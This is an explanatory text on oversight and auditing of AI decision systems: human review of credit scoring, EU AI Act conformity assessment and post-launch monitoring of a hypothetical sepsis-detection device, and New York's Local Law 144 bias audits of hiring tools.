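An experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger reliance on AI advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants selected three of five job candidates in each of four rounds, first without AI advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. Their choices tended to mirror the AI's racial bias. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another, whereas the applicants in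 the European study differed in education, income and interview score. Since reliance seems to depend so much on the task, a bank should measure how much its own staff rely on AI advice instead of using a published figure.

### When a log cannot support a finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 and still be unable to support a finding about oversight under Article 14. He considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person could have intervened. A record can be used to answer such a question only if two situations with opposite answers could not have produced that same record.

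According to Janssen, an adequate record must therefore assign events to the legally relevant category, for instance by marking data as protected. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from or whether someone had authority at that moment. A bare log gives only each action, its time and whether the rules permitted it, so it lacks both the category and the relation.

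For example, a bank's log might contain the entry "10:14:09, refusal confirmed, employee 27". The employee may have had the power to reverse the refusal and a full day to do so, or the software may have sent the refusal a second later, after which only a manager could recall it. To establish whether the employee could intervene, the log would also have to record her permissions, when she opened the case and when the refusal took effect.

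Janssen is mainly concerned with AI agents, systems that choose their own steps while they run. In his example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, but information from the documents must not reach the traders. A list of the two agents' actions can't show whether it did, because the list doesn't link the message to its source. A bank would have the same problem if one agent read a customer's payments to a clinic and another wrote the loan recommendation. Even a more detailed record can't trace information inside a model, or through a summary that omits its sources, unless the developers have found a way to capture these steps.

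The argument is sound but close to true by definition, since Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks the necessary information. He acknowledges that his criterion would be trivial if the logs companies already keep contain that information. He has planned but not yet run an experiment to find out, in which three panels of experts would get the same cases with different records: a bare log, a log that also traces where information came from, and a full record.

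His reading of Article 12 is also contestable, and he grades it that way. The article requires logs that help deployers monitor the system, so a log with too little detail for that purpose might breach Article 12 as well.

Janssen excludes statistical questions from his criterion. A better log could show whether employee 27 was able to stop a refusal at 10:14, but the bank would still need a test to find out whether its employees usually notice errors.

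### Do oversight duties create false comfort?

Critics of oversight duties can point out that a human signature makes a flawed system look safer than it is. In the European experiment, people passed on some of the AI's bias and added their own. Oversight can also make it unclear who is responsible. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research suggesting that people don't necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, because they shift the responsibility to it. Hubrig describes how banks and SCHUFA sent rejected applicants back and forth for years, each blaming the other.

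Superficial oversight can weaken loan applicants' legal position. The GDPR's restrictions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender has an incentive to add an employee who approves everything and then claim that a person decided. The SCHUFA judgment makes this harder, but only if the score was decisive, which the lender can dispute.

A bank that has measured its oversight can improve it. Abandoning human review would also have a drawback, because some applications don't fit the patterns a model has learned. HIIG, a German research institute, considers human judgment indispensable in credit lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A bank can provide both and then test its staff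 again.

Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors. The bank then changes the screen to show the applicant's payslip beside the score, and the reviewers catch 16 of 20 new errors of similar difficulty. If the new screen made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But an increase from 14 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

This reply is convincing only if somebody measures this, and the Act doesn't clearly require it. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and Article 26 doesn't mention testing the reviewers. The provider could fill part of this gap by running a planted-error test with bank staff before launch and including regular tests in the instructions for use, which the bank must follow. To detect discrimination, the bank would also have to compare final decisions across groups, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend, because reviewers can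 introduce bias that a test of the model alone would miss.

The measured catch rate also belongs in the provider's risk file. If the provider expects 300 wrong recommendations in 10,000 and finds that reviewers catch only 4% of them, it can't count on human oversight to make the remaining risk acceptable. It would have to improve the model or change the procedure, for example by withholding the score on every application the system would refuse until an employee has assessed the application herself.

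## A medical AI device: outside assessment and monitoring after launch

The provider of a credit-scoring system decides on its own whether its evidence on human oversight is good enough, but a company that sells hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis must also convince an outside assessor. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse and a fever, are common among hospital patients.

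Suppose a company has developed a tool that reads pulse, blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results from the patient record every 15 minutes. A machine-learning model turns them into a score from 0 to 100, and the tool alerts a nurse when the score reaches 60. The company wants to launch it in September 2028, a month after the AI Act's duties for regulated products begin.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under EU law. A sepsis tool would probably fall into class IIb, the second-highest risk class under the Medical Device Regulation, because its errors could seriously harm a patient. Devices in this class need a certificate from a notified body, so the tool would also be high-risk under the AI Act.

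### One assessment under two laws

A single notified body checks the tool against both laws. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, points out that the 2026 amendment kept this arrangement. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most product laws draw on eight standard assessment procedures, labelled A to H. The two laws on medical devices contain their own procedures instead. The usual procedure for a class IIb device already resembles the one in Annex VII of the AI Act: the notified body audits the quality management system, examines technical documentation and returns for an audit at least once a year.

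The amended Article 43(3) adds the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and the quality-system check under Article 17 to this procedure, and it gives the notified body most of the powers in Annex VII. Annex VII's rules on issuing certificates and approving later changes do not apply, so the company must follow device law on both.

Device law requires clinical evidence that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, which the company might supply with a study showing that patients received antibiotics sooner. The AI Act also requires evidence on whether the training data included enough patients over 80, whether the log records every alert, and whether nurses can recognise a misleading score, none of which such a study would establish.

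The company can add the AI Act's elements to the quality management system it already runs under device law, so it doesn't need a second one. For instance, it can extend its complaints procedure to cover alerts that came too late. The amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the Commission to publish, by 1 August 2027, guidelines on combining the two sets of duties.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that letting product law determine which AI components count as high-risk leaves out risks specific to AI. They also doubt that all the borrowed procedures suit AI. The objection is weaker for the sepsis tool, since the Medical Device Regulation has a classification rule written for software.

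### What the notified body may demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* starts with the quality management system. The company submits its procedures, a list of all AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and must give reasons. If the company later wants to change the quality management system or add another AI system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether a reassessment is needed.

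The notified body may have full access to the sepsis tool's training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. This access can be remote, which matters when hospitals will not let patient records leave their own servers. An assessor could count the patients over 80, or check whether the same patients appear in both the training and the test data. Such an overlap would make the tool's performance look better than it is.

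The notified body can then ask for more evidence. For example, if the company tested the tool only at the three hospitals that supplied its training data, the notified body can require a test at a fourth, where doctors order blood tests less often and many values are missing. If the notified body is still not satisfied with the company's tests, Annex VII requires it to carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.

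The notified body may access the model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and made a reasoned request. Trade secret law still applies. Assessors will seldom need this access, because they can learn a lot by feeding the tool altered patient records and observing how the score changes.

If the training data fail the Act's requirements, the company has to retrain the model before applying again. The notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data.

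After certification, the notified body periodically audits the company. It may enter the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its AI systems, and it may run further tests on a certified system. The stated purpose of these audits is to check that the company follows its approved quality system, which is narrower than checking that the tool works. A company could measure a falling detection rate every quarter, as its procedures require, and still pass if the auditor checked only that the reports existed. A good auditor would read the figures, ask what the company did about them, and run further tests if the answer was weak.

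The draft standard prEN 18285 may eventually make these assessments more uniform. It covers the types of evidence for each requirement, the depth of audits and the use of samples, according to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026). Until such a standard is available, two notified bodies could reasonably demand different tests of the same tool.

One weakness of outside assessment is that the company chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised such contractual ties. Annex VII requires applicants to declare that they have not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents them from trying several at once, but the body still depends on them financially. Even so, the assessor has less to gain from an early launch than the head of product who approved the CV tool in the earlier example.

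### Who may carry out the assessment

*Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the last step in designating a notified body, in which the national authority officially informs the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the body. Germany plans to assign this task to the authorities that already do it under the product laws.

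As of December 2026, probably no bodies have been designated under the AI Act. While the amending law was still a proposal, Team-NB expected that designation procedures might begin in early 2027, once the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary rules. By 17 June 2026, only nine member states had named both a market surveillance authority and an authority to designate notified bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must keep a public list of designated bodies up to date, so a provider can check a body's status before signing a contract.

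In March 2026, DEKRA (2026) described itself as the first accredited certification body for biometric AI systems under the Act, and BSI (2026) reported a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council for the same field. Neither accreditation concerns medical devices. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent to do certain assessments, but it does not replace designation.

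To avoid a standstill, Article 43(3) lets bodies already designated under product law assess AI in the meantime, but only if that designation included a check against four paragraphs of the AI Act's Article 31. These paragraphs require the body to be independent of the provider, take no part in developing the system, be professionally competent, and have enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data.

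Their deadline to apply for designation is 28 January 2028, more than six months before the duties for medical devices begin. Article 43(3) does not specify when their interim power ends, but Recital 18 of the amending law describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would also take it to late January 2028. If that is right, a body that applied on the last day and was still waiting for a decision in August 2028 could not assess the sepsis tool. The article's wording fits a more generous reading, in which a body that applies on time keeps its power until the authority decides. This is probably the better reading because a recital can't override an article, but the company would be unwise to depend on it.

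The company should also check that the notified body's designation covers its tool. A new Annex XIV divides AI systems by product and technology and gives each group a code. A notified body for the sepsis tool would need AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0201 for machine learning on structured data, such as laboratory values. If a later version also processes nurses' notes, the body will probably need the code for text as well. Existing notified bodies can reuse their documents when they apply for designation, and a body that works under several product laws has to apply only once.

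The other worry is capacity. The 41 medical device bodies in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) had issued 17,260 certificates under the current device laws by the end of 2025. Two had issued more than 1,000 each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300 each, so a delay at one of the large bodies would affect many manufacturers. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and even a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices. Its members would benefit from a simpler designation procedure, but the missing standards and the late authorities give some support to its warning.

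### A sample monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system actively and systematically throughout its lifetime. Because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, the notified body can challenge it before launch, when the company can still add a data field to the software or a clause to the sales contract. The company also commits to limits in the plan before it knows the results, so an auditor can see the original limit if the company later relaxes one that the tool has just exceeded.

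Medical device law already requires a plan for monitoring after launch, and the company may add the AI Act's elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent. The Commission's template, due by 2 September 2027, will be voluntary because providers should be free to fit the monitoring system to their own organisation (recital 41 of the amending law). A company that wants its certificate by August 2028 may have to submit its file before the template appears, or soon afterwards.

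A short plan for the sepsis tool could look like this. The company has declared that the tool detects 70% of sepsis cases before they begin and that 25% of patients with an alert develop sepsis.

| Metric | Threshold for action | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases with an earlier alert | Below 60% at one hospital, or 66% at all hospitals together | Quarterly | Examine the missed cases with doctors within 30 days; correct the tool or suspend its use |
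| Patients with an alert who develop sepsis | Below 18% | Quarterly | Check the alert threshold and recent changes in the patient population |
| Alerts per 100 patients per day | 50% above the average of the past three months | Weekly | Contact the hospital within two working days |
| Scores calculated without recent laboratory results | Above 15% | Weekly | Repair the data connection or warn staff |
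| Difference in detection between patients under and over 75 | More than 10 percentage points over four quarters | Yearly | Reopen the risk file and test a correction |
| Alerts that a nurse opens within 30 minutes | Below 70% | Monthly | Review the workload and the design of the alert |

Suppose 12 hospitals use the tool and each has 125 sepsis cases per quarter. At a true detection rate of 70%, the standard error for one hospital is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 125), or about 4 percentage points. A result below 60% would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of quarterly reviews, or about one false alarm every three years across the 12 hospitals. If the rate at one hospital fell to 55%, the company would notice in the first quarter about 85% of the time.

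A fall to 62% is harder to detect. A single hospital's result would fall below the 60% limit in only about 30% of quarters, so the plan has a second limit for all hospitals combined. With 1,500 cases, the standard error shrinks to about 1.2 points, so a fall to 62% across all hospitals would almost certainly trigger a review. The company needs both limits because a serious failure at one hospital might not show in the combined figure.

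The plan must also define sepsis and when it begins, since different medical definitions would produce different detection rates. Even with a fixed definition, a useful alert can be recorded as false. If a nurse responds to an alert and antibiotics stop the infection early, the patient may never meet the definition. Doctors could review a sample of apparently false alerts to estimate how often this happens.

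### How hospital data reach the company

The tool's event log contains scores and alerts, but the patient's outcome is in the hospital's records. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool and, where relevant, inform the provider, but it does not clearly require the hospital to send regular outcome data for every patient. The company therefore needs a contract under which each hospital matches alerts with diagnoses and treatment times and sends the results. Suspected serious incidents have a separate, faster reporting procedure.

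Monthly totals for each hospital and age group would be enough for most of the table, and the company wouldn't need to hold patients' records. But totals can't be recalculated under a new definition of sepsis or used to find out why the tool missed a particular patient. For those purposes, hospitals could keep the matched records for an agreed period and let the company's doctors examine selected cases on site.

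The hospital also has to report changes in its own practice. If a laboratory starts reporting a value in different units, every score can be wrong even though the tool has not changed. Such an error might show up in the weekly alert count, but a call from the hospital beforehand would prevent it.

### The Epic sepsis model

An American example shows how much a developer's figures can differ from those a hospital measures. Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, built a sepsis model into its software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis receives a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

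Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the scores before the onset of sepsis with the patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63.

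At an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. These included 843 of the sepsis cases, so the model missed the other 1,709, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had also recognised many of these cases themselves. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all those with sepsis.

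Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers were supposed to do before using it. The study also covered only one medical centre and defined sepsis differently from Epic, which had relied on billing codes. When Wong and colleagues instead tested how well the model predicted whether sepsis would begin within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, close to the lower end of Epic's range. These points weaken the comparison between 0.63 and Epic's figures. They weaken the finding about missed cases much less, since the researchers counted those cases at a threshold that a hospital following Epic's advice could have chosen.

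The model's alert rate also changed when its patients changed. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, according to a later research letter by Wong and colleagues. The Michigan hospital paused the alerts. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. The company adopted a more common definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

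Under Annex VII, a notified body could have required a test outside the three original health systems, which might have exposed the model's weak detection before any hospital bought it. A test in 2018 could not have included COVID-19 patients. A weekly alert count like the one in the sample plan would have revealed the change during the pandemic within days, but not its cause.

### Evidence from AI in routine care

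A much larger study of a device in routine use had better results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images and could choose whether to use an AI system that marked suspicious areas and images that looked normal. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.7 without it. They did not call back more women for further tests with AI support (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3 per 1,000).

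The comparison is less reliable because the radiologists chose whether to use the system and may have used it on different kinds of cases. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but could not rule it out, and some of them worked for the system's manufacturer. Still, the study compared patients treated with and without the AI system, so it could estimate whether the system improved care. The sample plan for the sepsis tool has no such comparison, but the company could make a similar one if hospitals introduced the tool one ward at a time, in random order.

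*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' performance without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find polyps in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

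The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study can't prove this because patients and workloads may also have changed. If the effect is real, the device's records would not show it, since the decline occurred while the device was off. The same could happen to nurses who have worked with sepsis alerts for years. The company could compare how quickly staff recognise sepsis during maintenance outages with how quickly they did so before the tool arrived, although outages are short and would provide few cases.

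### When an update requires a new assessment

Each time the sepsis company corrects a fault found through monitoring, it changes the system that the notified body assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This applies even if only the hospital that already uses the system receives the new version.

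For systems that continue to learn after launch, Article 43(4) states that changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. VDE summarises this exception as covering "pre‑determined and documented" changes. For other systems, the definition of a substantial change already excludes planned changes.

The company could use this to plan to retrain the device each year on data from new patients, with the same inputs. Its file would specify the test data, the minimum detection rate for each age group and the maximum number of false alerts. It could also let hospitals set the alert threshold from 55 to 65, if its tests covered the whole range.

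| Change to the sepsis tool | Probable result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A hospital moves the threshold from 60 to 57 | Planned, so no new assessment |
| The yearly retraining passes every test in the file | Planned, so no new assessment |
| The company retrains the model during an epidemic and adds a correction for age | Unplanned; new assessment if the change affects compliance |
| A language model adds information from nurses' notes | Unplanned; new assessment very likely |
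| Hospitals may use the tool for children as well as adults | New purpose, so new assessment |

The Act does not specify how precisely the file must describe planned changes. If the file allowed the company to "improve the model as necessary", the exception would cover almost any change. The notified body should therefore insist that the plan set limits on changes and include tests for them. Medical device law has its own rules on changes that could affect safety or performance, so an update that needs no new assessment under the AI Act may still need the notified body's approval.

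It is also unclear which changes "affect" compliance. A broad reading would include improvements, which would discourage the company from fixing a dangerous fault quickly. A narrower reading would include only changes that might cause the system to fail a requirement, but the company would need test results to know which changes those are. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

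#### Is it still the same system?

The old philosophical puzzle behind this is whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies it to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many doctors disagree.

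Ferrario proposes comparing three characteristics of the system before and after the changes. The first is its function, here sorting patients. The second is its "trustworthiness profile", the commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and useful explanations. The third is how well the system meets these commitments overall. It remains the same system only if all three stay the same. The emergency system's function has not changed, but the fairness constraints and the new explanations alter its profile. Ferrario concludes that the original system has ceased to exist, unless the provider specified such changes in advance.

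This is why stable accuracy does not show that a system is still the same system. It can be as accurate as before but treat older patients differently, or give explanations that no longer help anyone. But Ferrario's test is stricter than the Act's definition. Taken literally, it would make a slightly more reliable version a different system, whereas the Act's definition depends on whether the change affected compliance or the intended purpose. The overall level of trustworthiness also depends on how its parts are weighted, so a gain in detection could cancel out a loss in fairness. Ferrario offers the framework as a conceptual aid for auditors and does not claim to have validated it as a compliance procedure.

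Two hospitals using the system at the same time may set the sepsis threshold differently, say at 55 and 65, or their laboratories may supply different inputs. Monitoring results from one hospital then may not apply to the other. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test for when two such versions count as the same. The company should at least record each hospital's version and settings and compare the results before combining them. If a hospital's own engineers make a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider under Article 25.

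### Renewing the certificate

A certificate issued in August 2028 would expire by August 2033, since the maximum term is five years. When reassessing the system for renewal, the notified body can use almost five years of hospital data. It can compare the declared detection rate of 70% with results from some 30,000 sepsis cases and ask why the company did or did not act when a hospital's results crossed a limit. Even before renewal, the body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider fails to correct it in time.

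Taylor (2026) reports in *Euro Roundup* that the Commission has proposed removing the five-year limit on medical device certificates because renewals create administrative work, uncertainty and unnecessary costs. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. This could be an improvement for AI, since a model can deteriorate within weeks and a review in the second year is more useful than a renewal in the fifth. But that would depend on how soon and how closely the notified body looked, and on whether hospitals had supplied the outcome data by then.

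## New York's hiring-algorithm law: an audit that needs data from use

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. These yearly audits rely mainly on new results from real use, whereas European assessors must judge a new AI system before it has any customers. The law also differs from the AI Act in putting the duty on the employer rather than the provider, and in prescribing essentially one calculation.

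### Who needs an audit

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software meets the second condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

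An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score and 60% on an interview therefore needs no audit. If it instead gives the interview and references 30% each, it does need one, because the score now has the largest weight, even though that weight is still 40%.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must then publish on its website the date of the audit, a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. The summary explains where the data came from and gives the results for each group. The employer must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

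The law sets no minimum result. An employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Whose data the auditor may use

The rule defines "historical data" as data that employers collect while using the tool to assess real candidates, and "test data" as any other data. An audit must normally use historical data, but the rule gives three examples of what an employer or agency may do instead.

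| Situation | Permitted data |
|---|---|
| It has never used the tool | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
| It has used the tool for six months and has too little data of its own | Historical data from several employers, if it contributes its own; or test data |
| It has used the tool for three years and has enough data | Its own historical data, or data from several employers if it contributes its own; no test data |

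The audit of a new tool can use test data only until there are enough real results. The rule says "enough" means sufficient for a "statistically significant bias audit", but does not specify how many applicants this takes. It also does not require employers to ask applicants for their sex and race. An employer that never asked could argue every year that it had too little historical data and use test data again. This is realistic because many employers do not track this information, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

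Pooling data across employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. An employer that contributes 500 applicants to a pool of 50,000 supplies 1% of the data, so its recruiters could be selecting women half as often as men without visibly changing the published result.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. The audits appeared in 44 reports, of which 75% used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data were worthless as evidence because a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, which would make almost any tool look fair. It was often impossible to tell how much of the historical data came from the employer that had posted the report.

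### Calculating the impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer moves forward in the hiring process or whom the tool places in a particular class. The impact ratio compares this rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the employer uses a tool to select 400 of the men and 300 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The group with the highest selection rate always has a ratio of 1.

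If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The ratio then compares these rates. For both kinds of tool, the auditor must compare the sexes, the racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb rather than a legal standard, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it, but a ratio of 0.75 would still concern an employer's lawyers.

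### Missing data and small groups

Now suppose that another 200 people applied without stating their sex. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much such gaps could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the employer selected s, and x applicants are unknown, its true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

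s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If all 200 unknown applicants are women whom the employer rejected, the selection rate for women is 300 / 1,200, or 25%. If they are all women whom it selected, the rate is 500 / 1,200, or about 42%. With the men's rate fixed at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.04. These extremes are unlikely, but even if only half of the unknown applicants are women, the range is 0.68 to 0.91, which still includes 0.8.

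Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Where an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, the researchers calculated the range of values each impact ratio could take, depending on those applicants' race or sex. The lower end was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic makeup as the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

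Small groups make the ratio unstable even when the data are complete. In one of the Department's sample tables, an employer selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The same sample includes 250 people of unknown sex or race, so this group's ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84, depending on which of them belong to it.

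An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small for a reliable estimate. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough to estimate it reliably. In the Department's other sample table, which covers scores for "culture fit", four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of 168 applicants, so the auditor must include their ratio. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, every other group's ratio would have been a quarter lower.

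Auditors can also leave out part of the historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses this. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The search for published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and then wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

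| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers with missing audits did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this claim, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor a violation.

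The study has other limits. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Employers may also have published more since. Even so, Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

Employers have a reason to keep bad audit results private. Failing to publish can cost them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but publishing a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in a discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

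The early audits fit this account, since only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. In the later and larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is higher partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and one audit can contain 23 ratios or more. But it also shows that many employers and vendors published unflattering results.

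### Who checks the audits

The Department relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the Department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

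The Department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so even a careful review would have missed the most basic violation, which is posting nothing at all.

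The city demanded data from use, but it did not require employers to record the sex and race of every applicant, and the authority rarely checked what employers published. Requiring employers to collect this information would not have been enough on its own, because applicants can refuse to answer. But the law could have required auditors to show how much the missing answers might change each ratio.

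The Department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits and may gain from stricter enforcement, the Department declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

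Recent changes could improve enforcement, but the definition of a covered tool and the data rules appear unchanged. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, Local Law 25 of 2026, orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

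### A first step, and what one ratio leaves out

Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It has produced new evidence, including the collection of 116 audits that outsiders have criticised. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law, despite serious flaws, is achieving some first steps by making employers measure results, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers have stopped using the tools in New York, even without enforcement. The law requires no figures on human decisions, so nobody can tell whether those employers returned to recruiters who are more biased than the software, which would leave applicants worse off.

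More complete data would not resolve the objection that the ratio measures too little. The ratio does not show whether a tool picks good employees. An employer that chose candidates by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, and a "culture fit" score could pass the audit without predicting job performance. The required categories also exclude age, disability and pregnancy. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to carry out these audits, also identify demographic coverage and data reliability as problems.

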